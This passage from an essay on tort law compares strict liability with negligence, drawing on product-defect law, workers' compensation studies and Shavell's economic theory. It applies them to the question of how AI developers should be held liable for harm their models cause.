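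The American Law Institute adopted a similar rule in 1964, according to its page on the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, and published it in 1965 as section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under the section, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" is liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the seller took all possible care and had no contract with the victim. The rule applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. The official commentary, as paraphrased by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, treats accidental injuries as a cost of production that sellers can insure against. The vast majority of states adopted the section.

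Of the plaintiffs in these cases, only the Henningsens needed the new rule, which did not depend on fault. Escola won on a negligence claim. Traynor noted that the jury could reasonably have found the Shopsmith's manufacturer negligent, because Greenman's experts had testified that the tool's set screws were inadequate and that better fastenings existed.

### Three kinds of defect

Section 402A did not distinguish between kinds of defect. The Restatement (Third), which the institute approved in 1997 and published in 1998, has separate rules for defects in manufacture, design and warnings. If a single Shopsmith leaves the factory with a cracked screw, it has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from its intended design. If the plans call for screws that are too weak, every Shopsmith has a design defect. If the owner must tighten the screws to keep them from working loose and the manual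 does not say so, the instructions are defective.

Makers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, however careful they were. But a plaintiff who challenges a design or warning must show that a "reasonable" alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

An accident can destroy the evidence of a defect, as it did for Helen Henningsen. Under section 3 of *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997), a jury may still infer a defect that the plaintiff cannot identify, if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes were not solely responsible. This is *res ipsa loquitur* again, but the jury infers a defect instead of carelessness.

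Defects are harder to prove in Texas. Tiburicio Ledesma's Ford pickup was about three months old when its rear axle came loose. He said this made him hit two parked cars, while Ford said the collision tore the axle loose. A jury awarded him $215,380, but in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI reprints, the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The court added that a malfunction alone is not generally enough in Texas and that the plaintiff must identify a specific defect and rule out other causes, so Helen Henningsen might well have lost there.

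### How design cases moved back towards negligence

Courts have used two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user, with the knowledge common in the community, would expect. This test works well for a bottle that explodes, because ordinary users expect bottles not to explode. It is much less helpful for deciding how well a car's roof should hold up in a crash at 60 miles an hour. It can also let the maker of an obviously dangerous machine avoid liability, since nobody expected the machine to be safe.

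Under the risk-utility test, the jury compares the design with a safer alternative, much as Learned Hand did when he considered whether someone should have been aboard the *Anna C*. Suppose flying wood will injure ten owners of a company's lathes, at a cost of $50,000 each, and a stronger clamp would prevent all ten injuries. If fitting the clamp to every lathe would cost $800,000, more than the $500,000 total cost of the injuries, the design without it is reasonable and the ten owners recover nothing on this ground.

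If the ten accidents instead come from ten lathes with cracked screws, the manufacturer pays all ten owners, even if finding the cracks would have cost $800,000. The manufacturer bears the residual harm from a manufacturing defect, while the user bears the residual harm from a reasonable design.

The Restatement (Third) adopted the risk-utility test and usually requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. James Henderson, one of its two drafters, acknowledged that the test comes from negligence. He said that the overwhelming majority of courts already used it and that consumer expectations were too vague to serve as a test on their own. He argued that a reasonable consumer can expect only a reasonable design with reasonable warnings, and that nobody is entitled to a design that would have prevented one injury but exposed other users to equal or greater danger.

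Henderson's argument is convincing about what a manufacturer should build, but less so about who should pay when a reasonable product hurts someone. Traynor wanted manufacturers to bear that cost because they could insure against it and their customers often could not, and that reason applies whether or not a better design existed. But he limited his rule to defective products, so he too needed a way to tell which designs were defective.

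The drafters also considered whether courts should be able to decide that a product should not be sold at all. Henderson reports that courts had refused to do this for cigarettes and handguns when no reasonable alternative design was available. Some participants in the project wanted an exception for products such as extremely dangerous toys. Baron Bramwell had told a jury in the 1850s that it could treat running locomotives as blameworthy in itself, but American judges have been unwilling to go that far with products.

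Plaintiffs' lawyers complained that the Restatement (Third) was a wish list for manufacturers, and not every state followed it. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have abolished or restricted the consumer expectations test. Pennsylvania's supreme court declined to adopt the Restatement (Third) in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), although it drew on some of the Restatement's principles.

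### Drivers in California and Germany

Eight years after *Greenman*, a Californian could recover from the maker of a defective car without proving fault, but strict liability did not extend to drivers. In *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971), a California court held that a driver who had a seizure at the wheel was liable only if negligent. A course outline from NYU Law (2014) notes that this was so even though the driver was the person best placed to avoid the accident.

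Germany had taken a different approach in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* of 3 May 1909, the year the English Court of Appeal refused to apply *Rylands* to a skidding bus. Magnus (2019) explains in *Autonomously driving cars and the law in Germany* that, under current law, the keeper of a car must pay for harm from its operation unless the cause was *force majeure*. The keeper, usually the owner, is the person who benefits from the car and decides who uses it and when. *Force majeure* means something external, unforeseeable and unavoidable, such as an avalanche where nobody would expect one. Courts rarely accept this defence. They rejected it when a storm blew a parked trailer into a car, partly because the media had warned of the storm the day before. A malfunction inside the vehicle never counts as *force majeure*, even if nobody could have foreseen it.

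A driver, unlike the keeper, does not have to pay if they can disprove fault. The *Road Traffic Act* (English translation) caps the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function was in use. *Reasonable, adequate and efficient allocation of liability costs for automated vehicles* (2018) adds that the owner must carry insurance, which also covers the driver.

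Ernst's *The Development of Traffic Liability* gives one reason why lawyers doubted that liability should depend on fault when railways arrived: the new technology made some accidents unavoidable, as cars can too. German judges also saw the spread of motoring as a reason to apply strict liability more widely. An earlier court had held that a vehicle was no longer "in operation" once it had broken down for more than a short time. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, abandoned that reading because traffic and its dangers had grown.

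### Aircraft: strict liability adopted and abandoned

American law on aircraft moved in the opposite direction, away from strict liability. The Washington Supreme Court's *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company* (1987) traces the history. In 1922, a national commission proposed a uniform law that made owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, and twenty-three states eventually enacted it. The first Restatement, in 1938, took the view that even a carefully built and flown aeroplane might crash onto the people below. By 1943 the commission considered the uniform law obsolete and withdrew it. Eighteen states still held owners strictly liable in 1945, but only six did in 1987.

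The American Law Institute was less consistent. By 1965, as the court in *Crist v. Civil Air Patrol* noted, it had limited strict liability to flights that were hazardous in themselves, such as tests of experimental aircraft. In 1977 it again recommended strict liability for all ground damage, but the court in *Crosby* found no case that relied on the new section.

In December 1984, a plane ran out of fuel over Seattle and came down on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage, causing $3,199.89 of damage. The owner and pilot blamed a defective valve. The majority held that Crosby had to prove negligence, because regulation and better technology had made the danger to people and property on the ground manageable with due care. It reasoned that flying was now common and "an integral part of modern society". It also noted that passengers had to prove negligence, and that crashes had so many possible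 causes that only a party at fault should pay.

Justice Brachtenbach, dissenting, thought it peculiar that a restaurant customer in Washington could recover without proof of fault when a wine glass shattered in his hand, while a homeowner could not when a plane hit his house. He borrowed the legal scholar Lawrence Vold's distinction between shared and one-sided risks. Drivers on a highway all benefit from it and endanger one another, so negligence is a fair rule between them. A pilot endangers a homeowner who does not endanger the pilot, and Vold thought such one-sided risks called for strict liability.

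Brachtenbach has the stronger argument about causes. A homeowner with a $3,200 loss probably cannot afford to investigate a crash that could have dozens of causes, though the majority reminded Crosby that he could use *res ipsa loquitur*, which would help. Vold's distinction does not fit the law perfectly, because a pedestrian poses little danger to a car but still has to prove negligence in most of the United States.

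### Which features went with strict liability?

| Machine or product | Rule | In common use? | Who was at risk? | Dangerous despite care? | Causes hard to find? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blasting, most US states | Strict | No | Neighbours | Yes | Seldom |
| Railway sparks, England after 1860 | Usually negligence | Yes | Neighbours | Yes | Sometimes |
| Aircraft, US states with the 1922 law | Strict for ground damage | No | People on the ground | Yes | Often |
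| Aircraft, most US states by 1987 | Negligence | Yes | People on the ground | Less so | Often |
| Cars, United States | Negligence for drivers | Yes | Mostly road users | To some extent | Sometimes |
| Cars, Germany | Strict for keepers | Yes | Mostly road users | To some extent | Sometimes |
| Manufacturing defects, US | Strict | Yes | Mostly users | Yes | Often |
| Design defects, Restatement (Third) | Close to negligence | Yes | Mostly users | Varies | Less often |

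American courts were most willing to hold a machine's operator strictly liable if the machine was uncommon, stayed dangerous despite care and threatened outsiders. Aircraft show how much the first two features mattered. A homeowner whose house was hit by a plane in 1987 was as much an outsider as one in 1922, and probably found it no easier to discover why the plane had crashed. But by 1987 flying had become common, and judges believed that careful operators could control the risk.

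For makers of products, common use counted in favour of strict liability. Traynor's argument depended on mass production, because a company with millions of customers can spread a loss thinly among them and knows far more than they do about how it makes its goods. Hidden causes mattered more in product cases than harm to outsiders, since most of the victims had chosen to use the product. Courts found it easier to apply something like negligence to designs, because manufacturers choose them deliberately and experts can compare them with alternatives.

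Cars are the clearest evidence that these features did not by themselves determine which liability rule applied, because Germany and the United States adopted opposite rules for them. German law also treated cars and aircraft differently. In 1912, according to a summary in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, Germany's highest court required proof of fault from a spectator injured by an airship's anchor chain in a storm, and found no fault. The Reichstag had passed a strict liability law for cars three years earlier, but had not yet passed one for airships.

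## Did liability without fault make machines safer?

Workplace deaths fell in some American industries after employers had to pay for more injuries, but they rose in coal mining. Much of the evidence comes from workers' compensation, which Fishback, in *The Irony of Reform* (2006), calls "a form of strict liability". Economists have also studied small aircraft, medical implants and other products. Liability made some of these products safer, but it made others scarce or their users less careful.

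### Deaths in factories, railways and mines

Workers' compensation made accidents much more expensive for employers. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that before the switch, the family of a worker killed on the job could expect about half a year's earnings, counting the many families who received nothing. In most states, the new benefits were worth two to eight years' earnings. This gave employers a stronger reason to prevent accidents, but workers who could count on compensation might take less care, which economists call moral hazard.

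Researchers mostly count deaths, because reports of lesser injuries changed along with the law. Before the change, workers seldom had much reason to report an injury when they expected no money for it. Fishback and Kantor note in the *Appendixes* (2000) to their book that reports of serious non-fatal accidents in Ohio rose from 795 in 1910 to 7,344 in 1912, while reported deaths rose only from 163 to 195.

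The main study of factories is by Chelius, who in 1976 compared deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles in twenty-six states between 1900 and 1940. He found that death rates fell after states passed employers' liability or workers' compensation laws, even after allowing for safety regulations. However, he had to divide deaths by each state's whole labour force, because nobody knew how many hours people spent near dangerous machines. Buffum reanalysed the data in 1992 with more control variables. He found the same fall in some of his calculations, but in others the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance. It is therefore plausible that workers' compensation saved lives in factories, but the evidence is not strong.

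The evidence from railways is better. Federal laws of 1906 and 1908 limited the defences that railways could use against injured employees. A death that had cost a railway perhaps $200 now cost $2,000, according to Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. Buffum found that the federal law reduced accident rates, and Aldrich (2001), in *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, calls the evidence that railways responded to liability compelling. Companies began surprise checks on whether train crews followed the rules, and invested in signals that also made trains run more efficiently. But injured railway employees still had to prove negligence, so the improvement came from making negligence claims easier to win, not from strict liability.

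Coal mining became more dangerous under laws that increased employers' liability. Fishback compared twenty-three coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for safety regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, days worked and strikes. Death rates were 28 per cent higher under workers' compensation and 20 per cent higher under employers' liability laws. An increase of 20 per cent meant one more death a year for every 965 miners. Buffum found similar increases using data he compiled independently.

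Fishback and Kantor argue that miners could prevent many of these accidents much more cheaply than their employers could. Miners worked in separate rooms and were mostly paid by the ton, so they lost pay when they stopped loading coal to set props that held up the roof. Under the old rules, a miner hurt by a roof fall would probably get little or nothing, because the employer could blame him for not setting the props. Once he could count on compensation, he could take more risks and earn more. Few miners expected to die this way, since only one accident in fifty to a hundred was fatal.

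A mine owner would have needed many more supervisors to stop miners from working carelessly, and it was cheaper to pay the claims. A factory foreman could probably see sixty workers in two hours, while a mine foreman needed a day to see as many. Factory owners could also put guards over blades and gears, which protected careless workers as well as careful ones.

Aldrich is not entirely convinced that moral hazard explains the increase in coal deaths. Metal mines must also have been hard to supervise, yet deaths there fell. He suggests that bad mining practices during the First World War and new machinery may have made coal mines more dangerous at about the same time. Buffum's similar result does not rule this out, because the same changes could have affected his figures. The increase looks real, but moral hazard may explain only part of it.

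Veljanovski (2021), in *The Impact of Employers' Liability on 19th‐Century U.K. Coalmining Fatalities*, found little evidence that the Employers' Liability Act of 1880 or the compensation law of 1897 affected deaths in British coal mines. He analysed death rates and wages from 1873 to 1914, and found some evidence that the reforms had little effect because wages adjusted. Miners may already have been demanding extra pay in dangerous pits. If compensation then replaced some of that pay, the owners' costs would have changed little, and so would their incentive to prevent accidents.

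It is hard to isolate a law's effect using figures from a single country, because so much else changes over forty years. For example, Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, attribute part of the fall in European mining deaths to better safety lamps and ventilation. The American studies have an advantage because states adopted their laws in different years, so researchers can compare states with and without them.

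### Premiums, inspections and safety departments

Most employers bought insurance against accident claims, so preventing accidents saved them money only if it lowered their premiums. Suppose guards on a sawmill's blades cost $300 a year and prevent $500 of claims. If the insurer cuts the premium by $500, the owner gains $200 a year by fitting them. If every sawmill pays the same premium, an owner who fits guards loses $300 a year.

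Under experience rating, insurers tie a customer's premium to its accident record. Fishback and Kantor explain that early insurers were better at setting rates for whole industries than for individual firms. Insurers also relied on inspectors, who compared each coal mine with an "ideal" mine, and owners of safer mines paid less.

Large companies responded by guarding machines, requiring hard hats and safety glasses, and setting up safety departments run by engineers. Aldrich reports that deaths in the steel industry fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39. Factories were also switching to electric power and hiring fewer inexperienced workers, so liability was not the only reason. Small companies, which paid much the same premium whatever their accident record, made less progress, as we would expect if premiums mattered. But they also had less money to spend on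 engineers.

Germany's insurance law of 1884 had a similar flaw. Guinnane and Streb (2012), in *Incentives that Saved Lives*, find that it compensated workers but at first failed to stop accident rates from growing. A firm's premiums depended more on the accidents of its whole group of firms than on its own, so a factory owner who made the work safer could expect little reward. According to *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives* (2015), the published version of the paper, the government regulator increasingly required firms to adopt particular safety measures.

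Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimate that workplace death rates in the modern United States would be more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. They combined a 1982 household survey with new government figures on deaths by occupation, and concluded that the effect of higher premiums on employers outweighed any moral hazard among workers. But every state had a compensation law by then, so they were estimating death rates for a situation outside their data. Fishback and Kantor add that most modern studies find more non-fatal injuries where benefits are more generous. Some of those injuries may be faked, or may be ones that workers would otherwise not have reported.

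A recent study from Argentina suggests that the threat of lawsuits can improve safety even when employers are already insured. Under a 1995 law, workers could not sue an insured employer unless it had injured them deliberately. In September 2004, the country's Supreme Court held this immunity unconstitutional, ruling in favour of Isacio Aquino, an injured worker who wanted more than the standard insurance benefits. In *When Justice Meets Safety*, González, Szyszko and Jouliá (2026) compared workplace accidents with commuting accidents, which employers can do little to prevent. After the ruling, workplace accidents fell by 16 to 27 per cent relative to commuting accidents. Injuries that are hard to verify, such as strains, did not increase, so there was no sign of moral hazard.

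The main weakness is that the ruling also gave employers a reason to hide accidents at work. If they hid more accidents after 2004, the fall would look larger than it was, so González and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they argue that under-reporting would make their estimate too low. The problem may not be serious, because workers had to report an accident to get treatment and benefits. The comparison is also less reliable in provinces with few accidents, where the two kinds of accident were following different trends before the ruling.

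### Who paid for workers' compensation?

Workers paid for much of their accident compensation through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years as workers' compensation laws came into force, allowing for product prices and workers' skills. The laws reduced hourly earnings by about 2.2 per cent in coal mining and 1.6 per cent in the lumber industry. In the unionised building trades, earnings fell by only 0.3 per cent, which could have been due to chance.

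A coal miner's wages fell by about 1.72 cents for every extra cent of compensation he could expect. Employers paid about 1.67 cents in insurance to provide that cent, because insurers had to cover their own expenses too. On these figures, miners paid the entire cost. The drop in wages was 2.68 cents for non-union miners and 0.44 cents for union members, although this gap disappears when Fishback and Kantor use a different statistical model for the whole period.

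Even workers who paid in full may have been better off, because accident insurance had been hard for them to buy. The insurer Aetna limited some coal miners to a death benefit of $250, while a doctor could buy $10,000 of cover. In a 1917–19 survey of working-class households, families saved less in states with higher benefits. Fishback and Kantor infer that families had been saving for accidents because they could not get enough insurance.

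Workers and customers can pay for their own protection through lower wages or higher prices. A bystander injured by a machine neither works for the machine's owner nor buys from them, so the owner cannot pass the cost of compensation back to the bystander.

### Vaccines and small aircraft

If a company expects to pay more in claims than it earns from a product, it may stop selling the product. By the mid-1980s, Americans were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three American manufacturers then left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). In 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation scheme, funded by a tax on each dose, and restricted lawsuits against the manufacturers.

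It is harder to tell whether the scheme encouraged companies to develop new vaccines. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) cites a study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that three policies supporting existing vaccines led to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. Only one of these policies was protection from lawsuits, and the other two directly increased demand for vaccines.

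Manufacturers of small private aircraft also faced a surge in claims. Nelson and Drews (*Strict Product Liability and Safety*, 2008) report that the manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and attribute a 90 per cent fall in sales of new aircraft to this increase. Pilots kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. If Nelson and Drews are right, strict liability made flying more dangerous, even if new planes became safer.

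In 1994 Congress protected manufacturers from most claims over small aircraft at least 18 years old. An encyclopedia article, *General Aviation Revitalization Act*, notes that production remained below its 1970s level and prices continued to rise. This suggests that liability was not the only cause of the industry's decline, although manufacturers could still face lawsuits over newer planes.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to study how liability affects plane owners and pilots. Manufacturers had built the exempt planes long before and no longer controlled them. Any change in safety therefore had to come from owners and pilots, as Tabarrok points out in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). After the manufacturers' liability ended, the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent, largely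 because people made modest changes in how much they flew and in what conditions.

Pilots, like coal miners, seem to have taken more care when they were less likely to be compensated. But the study cannot show whether liability makes manufacturers design safer planes, because a law passed in 1994 could not change the design of a plane built in 1970.

### Lawsuits and new products

The first two large studies of liability and innovation, both described by Galasso and Luo, linked greater liability to more innovation, although companies often warn that liability discourages it. In 1993, Viscusi and Moore reported that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent relatively more on research and development. This is only a correlation, and it may exist because innovative firms make riskier products. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found that patents for medical devices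 fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. One possible reason is that doctors who worried less about lawsuits had less demand for safer equipment.

Liability did hold back innovation in medical implants, where it fell on the suppliers of raw materials. Implant makers bought polymers from large chemical companies such as DuPont. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its products, and its patients sued DuPont instead. Other suppliers feared similar lawsuits and began to leave the implant market.

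Suppose a chemical company earns $200,000 a year from selling polymer to implant makers and faces a 5 per cent chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost it $10 million. Its expected legal costs are $500,000 a year, so it should stop selling to them, even if the implants are worth many millions to patients.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants that had prompted the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. The fall was larger among American firms than among foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so a general loss of confidence in implants probably does not explain it. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers who took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso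 and Luo estimated the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract the harm that some of those devices would have done.

Lawsuits against the device makers themselves did less damage. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed forty-five leading companies from 1995 to 2020. A company facing a large group of lawsuits over one type of device was about 40 per cent less likely to seek approval for new devices of that type while the litigation lasted, which was about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The company's other products were unaffected, and it filed no fewer patents. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were less likely to be linked to deaths and injuries than earlier ones.

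Lawsuits tend to follow products that are already failing, and a company might have stopped developing such products anyway. To test this, Galasso and Luo used a difference in how the U.S. Food and Drug Administration handled reports about devices. Between 1999 and 2019, it kept reports about some types of device in a database that the public could not see, which affected how likely people were to sue. The decline in new products still appeared when they used this variation in the likelihood of lawsuits, so the lawsuits probably caused it.

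### Which results carry over to AI developers?

Very little of this evidence compares strict liability with ordinary negligence. Workers' compensation replaced a version of negligence in which employers had three powerful defences, and it capped what they paid. The studies of innovation mostly measure the effect of more lawsuits or higher legal costs. They are better evidence about the effects of making companies pay for more injuries than about the effects of no longer requiring victims to prove fault.

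The difference between factories and coal mines is probably the most useful result for AI. Liability is more likely to reduce accidents if the company that pays can prevent them cheaply. A developer that can stop its model from giving wrong doses of methotrexate by testing and retraining it is in much the same position as a factory owner who can put a guard on a saw. If a stranger has altered model weights that the developer published, the developer is more like a mine owner who cannot see what is happening underground.

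Moral hazard could also carry over to AI. If a pharmacy chain expected the developer to pay for every wrong answer, it might spend less on checking the system's answers. Patients would also have less reason to double-check, though most would still want to avoid being harmed. Courts could limit the problem by making careless deployers pay a share and reducing the damages of careless users, a safeguard that workers' compensation lacked.

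Premiums tied to accident records would be much harder to copy for AI. Fishback and Kantor estimate that every 1,000 manufacturing workers in the 1910s suffered about two deaths, ten permanent partial disabilities and 120 temporary disabilities a year. An insurer receiving over 130 claims a year from a factory of that size could soon tell whether it was unusually dangerous. Insurers have no comparably long record for AI, and a developer may replace its model before claims over the old one are settled. Insurers would also learn little about the chance of a rare disaster from years of small claims. They could inspect developers, as they once inspected mines, but they would need to know which precautions work.

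Galasso and Luo suggest that something similar to the implant case could happen in AI, where harm is hard to predict and many of the firms building products are small enough to go bankrupt. The developer of a general-purpose model might refuse to sell to medical start-ups for fear of being sued in their place. The comparison is imperfect, though, because chemical companies had many other customers and could give up implants at little cost, whereas an AI developer may not want to abandon a market as large as medicine. A developer can also do more than a polymer supplier to make the finished product safe, because it trains the model that produces the answers.

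## When does strict liability give better incentives than negligence?

Past accidents provide little direct evidence, so the choice between strict liability and negligence rests largely on economic theory. In theory, strict liability gives better incentives when reasonable precautions still leave a lot of harm, or when courts cannot tell which precautions were reasonable. It can give worse incentives when injured people could easily have protected themselves, or when a product brings large benefits that earn its provider nothing.

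### Care and activity

The standard analysis comes from Shavell, a Harvard law and economics professor, who separates two decisions. One is how much care to take, such as how fast to drive. The other is how much of the risky activity to do, such as how many miles to drive, which he calls the activity level. In the 1980 article that first set out the argument, Shavell judged each rule by the total benefits of an activity minus the costs of precautions and accidents. He ignored legal costs and who ends up richer or poorer.

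Suppose a company's health chatbot gives dangerous advice that injures ten people a year, and each injury causes $500,000 of harm. A filter that blocks the worst answers would cost $2 million a year and cut injuries to four. It would prevent $3 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying.

If courts judge care accurately and the company can pay whatever they award, both rules lead it to buy the filter. Under negligence, it would owe at least $3 million a year without the filter, for the six injuries it should have prevented. Under strict liability, it would owe $5 million a year without the filter but spend $4 million with it, $2 million on the filter and $2 million on damages.

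The rules differ in whether the company must pay for the four injuries that still happen, which cause $2 million of harm a year. Suppose the company makes a profit of $1 million a year after buying the filter but before paying any damages. Under negligence it owes no damages, so it keeps the chatbot on sale. Under strict liability it would lose $1 million a year, so it withdraws the chatbot unless customers will pay enough extra to cover the loss.

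Withdrawing the chatbot is the right decision if nobody else benefits from it, because it causes $2 million of harm a year and earns the company only $1 million. But suppose it also brings $5 million a year in uncaptured benefits, meaning benefits to other people that the company isn't paid for. For example, it might prompt users to see a doctor early, which could be worth far more to them and their families than the subscription costs. Withdrawing it would then leave society $4 million a year worse off.

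Companies and individuals can also cut back on an activity without giving it up. In Shavell's example, a driver spends $50 worth of effort on being careful during a car trip and still imposes $70 of expected harm on other people. The trip is worthwhile only if it is worth more than $120 to the driver. A careful driver who is liable only for negligence ignores the $70 and will make a trip worth $80, but would stay at home under strict liability.

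Some scholars, including the judge Richard Posner, have doubted that strict liability would much reduce common activities, because they think people value them too highly to give them up. Shavell replies that someone who values driving can still drive less. Similarly, an AI developer could offer a model to fewer customers or switch off its riskiest features.

The difference between the rules shrinks as precautions become more effective. If the filter prevented all ten injuries, the company would have no injuries left to pay for, and it would keep the chatbot on sale under either rule. This is why Shavell thinks courts are right to ask whether an activity stays dangerous despite reasonable care.

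### Precautions that courts cannot judge

To apply negligence well, a court has to know what precautions were available, what they cost, how much harm they would have prevented and whether the defendant took them. Shavell points out that under strict liability, the court needs to know only how much harm the defendant caused.

This matters because many precautions are hard to examine in court. A judge may never learn how often a driver checked the mirrors, or whether a construction firm had good reason to replace an old crane. Negligence gives people little legal reason to take a precaution if they know no court will ask about it. If a court mistakenly believed that the filter cost $4 million, it would excuse the company for leaving the filter out, and six more people would be hurt every year. Under strict liability, the company would rely on its own, better figures. Courts can also wrongly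 find negligence, and companies that fear this may spend too much on precautions.

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) similarly argues that developers are best placed to discover what would make their AI systems safer. They might change a system's basic design, do more research on making it behave as intended, or use it inside the company for longer before releasing it. Outsiders would find it hard to say how much of this a reasonable developer should do.

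Strict liability does not solve every problem of information. Shavell's argument sets aside disputes about causation, which could be hard to resolve in AI cases. Courts may also award too little, and some injured people will never sue. If only two of the chatbot's four victims each year sued, the company would pay $1 million instead of $2 million and break even, so it might keep selling a product that did more harm than good.

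It is also unclear which rule would cost more to run. Strict liability might encourage more claims, because victims would not need to prove fault. But Shavell expects it to prevent some accidents and to make the remaining cases cheaper to try and easier to settle.

### When victims could protect themselves

Negligence has a corresponding advantage over strict liability, because it gives potential victims a reason to be careful. Drivers who take reasonable care owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so the pedestrians bear their own losses. Suppose a pedestrian values a walk along a busy road at $50, but the walk requires $10 worth of precautions and still carries $70 of expected injuries. Under negligence, the walk costs the pedestrian $80, so it makes sense to stay at home. Under strict liability, the driver pays for the injuries and the walk costs the pedestrian only $10, so it makes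 sense to go.

Courts can reduce the damages awarded to a pedestrian who darts into traffic. They are less likely to consider whether someone should have worn reflective clothing, and would hardly ever consider whether the walk was worth taking.

Shavell nevertheless believes that influencing the people who cause injuries is usually more important than influencing potential victims. Those who cause injuries tend to have more precautions available, and more complicated ones, while potential victims already have a strong reason to avoid being badly hurt. He presents this as a plausible intuition, but the studies of coal miners and private pilots are some evidence against it.

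The intuition is more convincing for bystanders. Someone whose identity an AI agent steals may never have heard of the company that made it, and could have done little to prevent the theft. Weil adds that users can switch to another company's product if a system harms them, which gives its developer some reason to make it safer, whereas strangers have no such influence. Users who understand a risk will also pay less for the product. The incentive argument for strict liability is therefore stronger for injuries to strangers than for injuries to well-informed users.

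### Can a court call the release itself careless?

Much of the dispute about AI developers' liability concerns models that are still dangerous after the developer has taken every known precaution. Weil compares the decision to release such a model with the decision to drive an SUV. If the driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been good enough.

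Weil expects courts to take the same approach to AI, asking whether the developer used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system. Weil considers this a serious gap because the best available techniques may not be good enough, and it may then be more responsible to wait until they improve. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar argument, citing nuclear waste, which remains hazardous however carefully people handle it.

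Weil argues in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, that some failures will come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". A court could not name any reasonable precaution that the developer had failed to take, so the victim would lose a negligence claim. The four people injured despite the filter in the health chatbot example would be in this position.

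Ramakrishnan replies that the court can treat the release itself as the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

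Ramakrishnan argues that courts do not question a motorist's choice to make a trip partly because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Society does not similarly accept a company releasing an AI system that has a significant chance of behaving dangerously. A developer that told a jury it could not reduce that risk would invite punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer defended itself by saying its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. For example, when the family of the teenager Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health.

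If courts could do this reliably, negligence would work better than strict liability in the chatbot example. A court would find the release careless if there were no uncaptured benefits, because the residual harm is greater than the profit, but reasonable if those benefits were worth $5 million. Under strict liability, the company would withdraw the chatbot in both cases.

Ramakrishnan is right that negligence law can reach the decision to release a product, but the precedents probably offer most victims little help. *Lance* concerned a drug that nobody should take, whereas a general-purpose model may be useful to millions of people. The woman in *Bolton* lost because balls left the ground so rarely that the club did not have to guard against it. Shavell cites a comment in the Restatement (Third) that negligence claims rarely target an entire activity, and American courts have been unwilling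 to declare that companies should not sell cigarettes or handguns. A jury would also have to weigh a model's benefits and harms across a very wide range of uses. A plaintiff might well win if a developer had ignored clear signs of serious danger, but Weil's concern is more persuasive when the danger was moderate and the model was widely useful.

### Benefits that earn the developer nothing

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, although the developer earns only part of the value the model creates. Baron Bramwell's test in *Powell v Fall* has the same weakness, because it measures a machine's value by what its owner earns. Ramakrishnan thinks the gap between earnings and value is especially likely to be large for general-purpose models, which have a vast range of uses, like computers and the internet. The gap may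 be widest for models that developers give away. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers.

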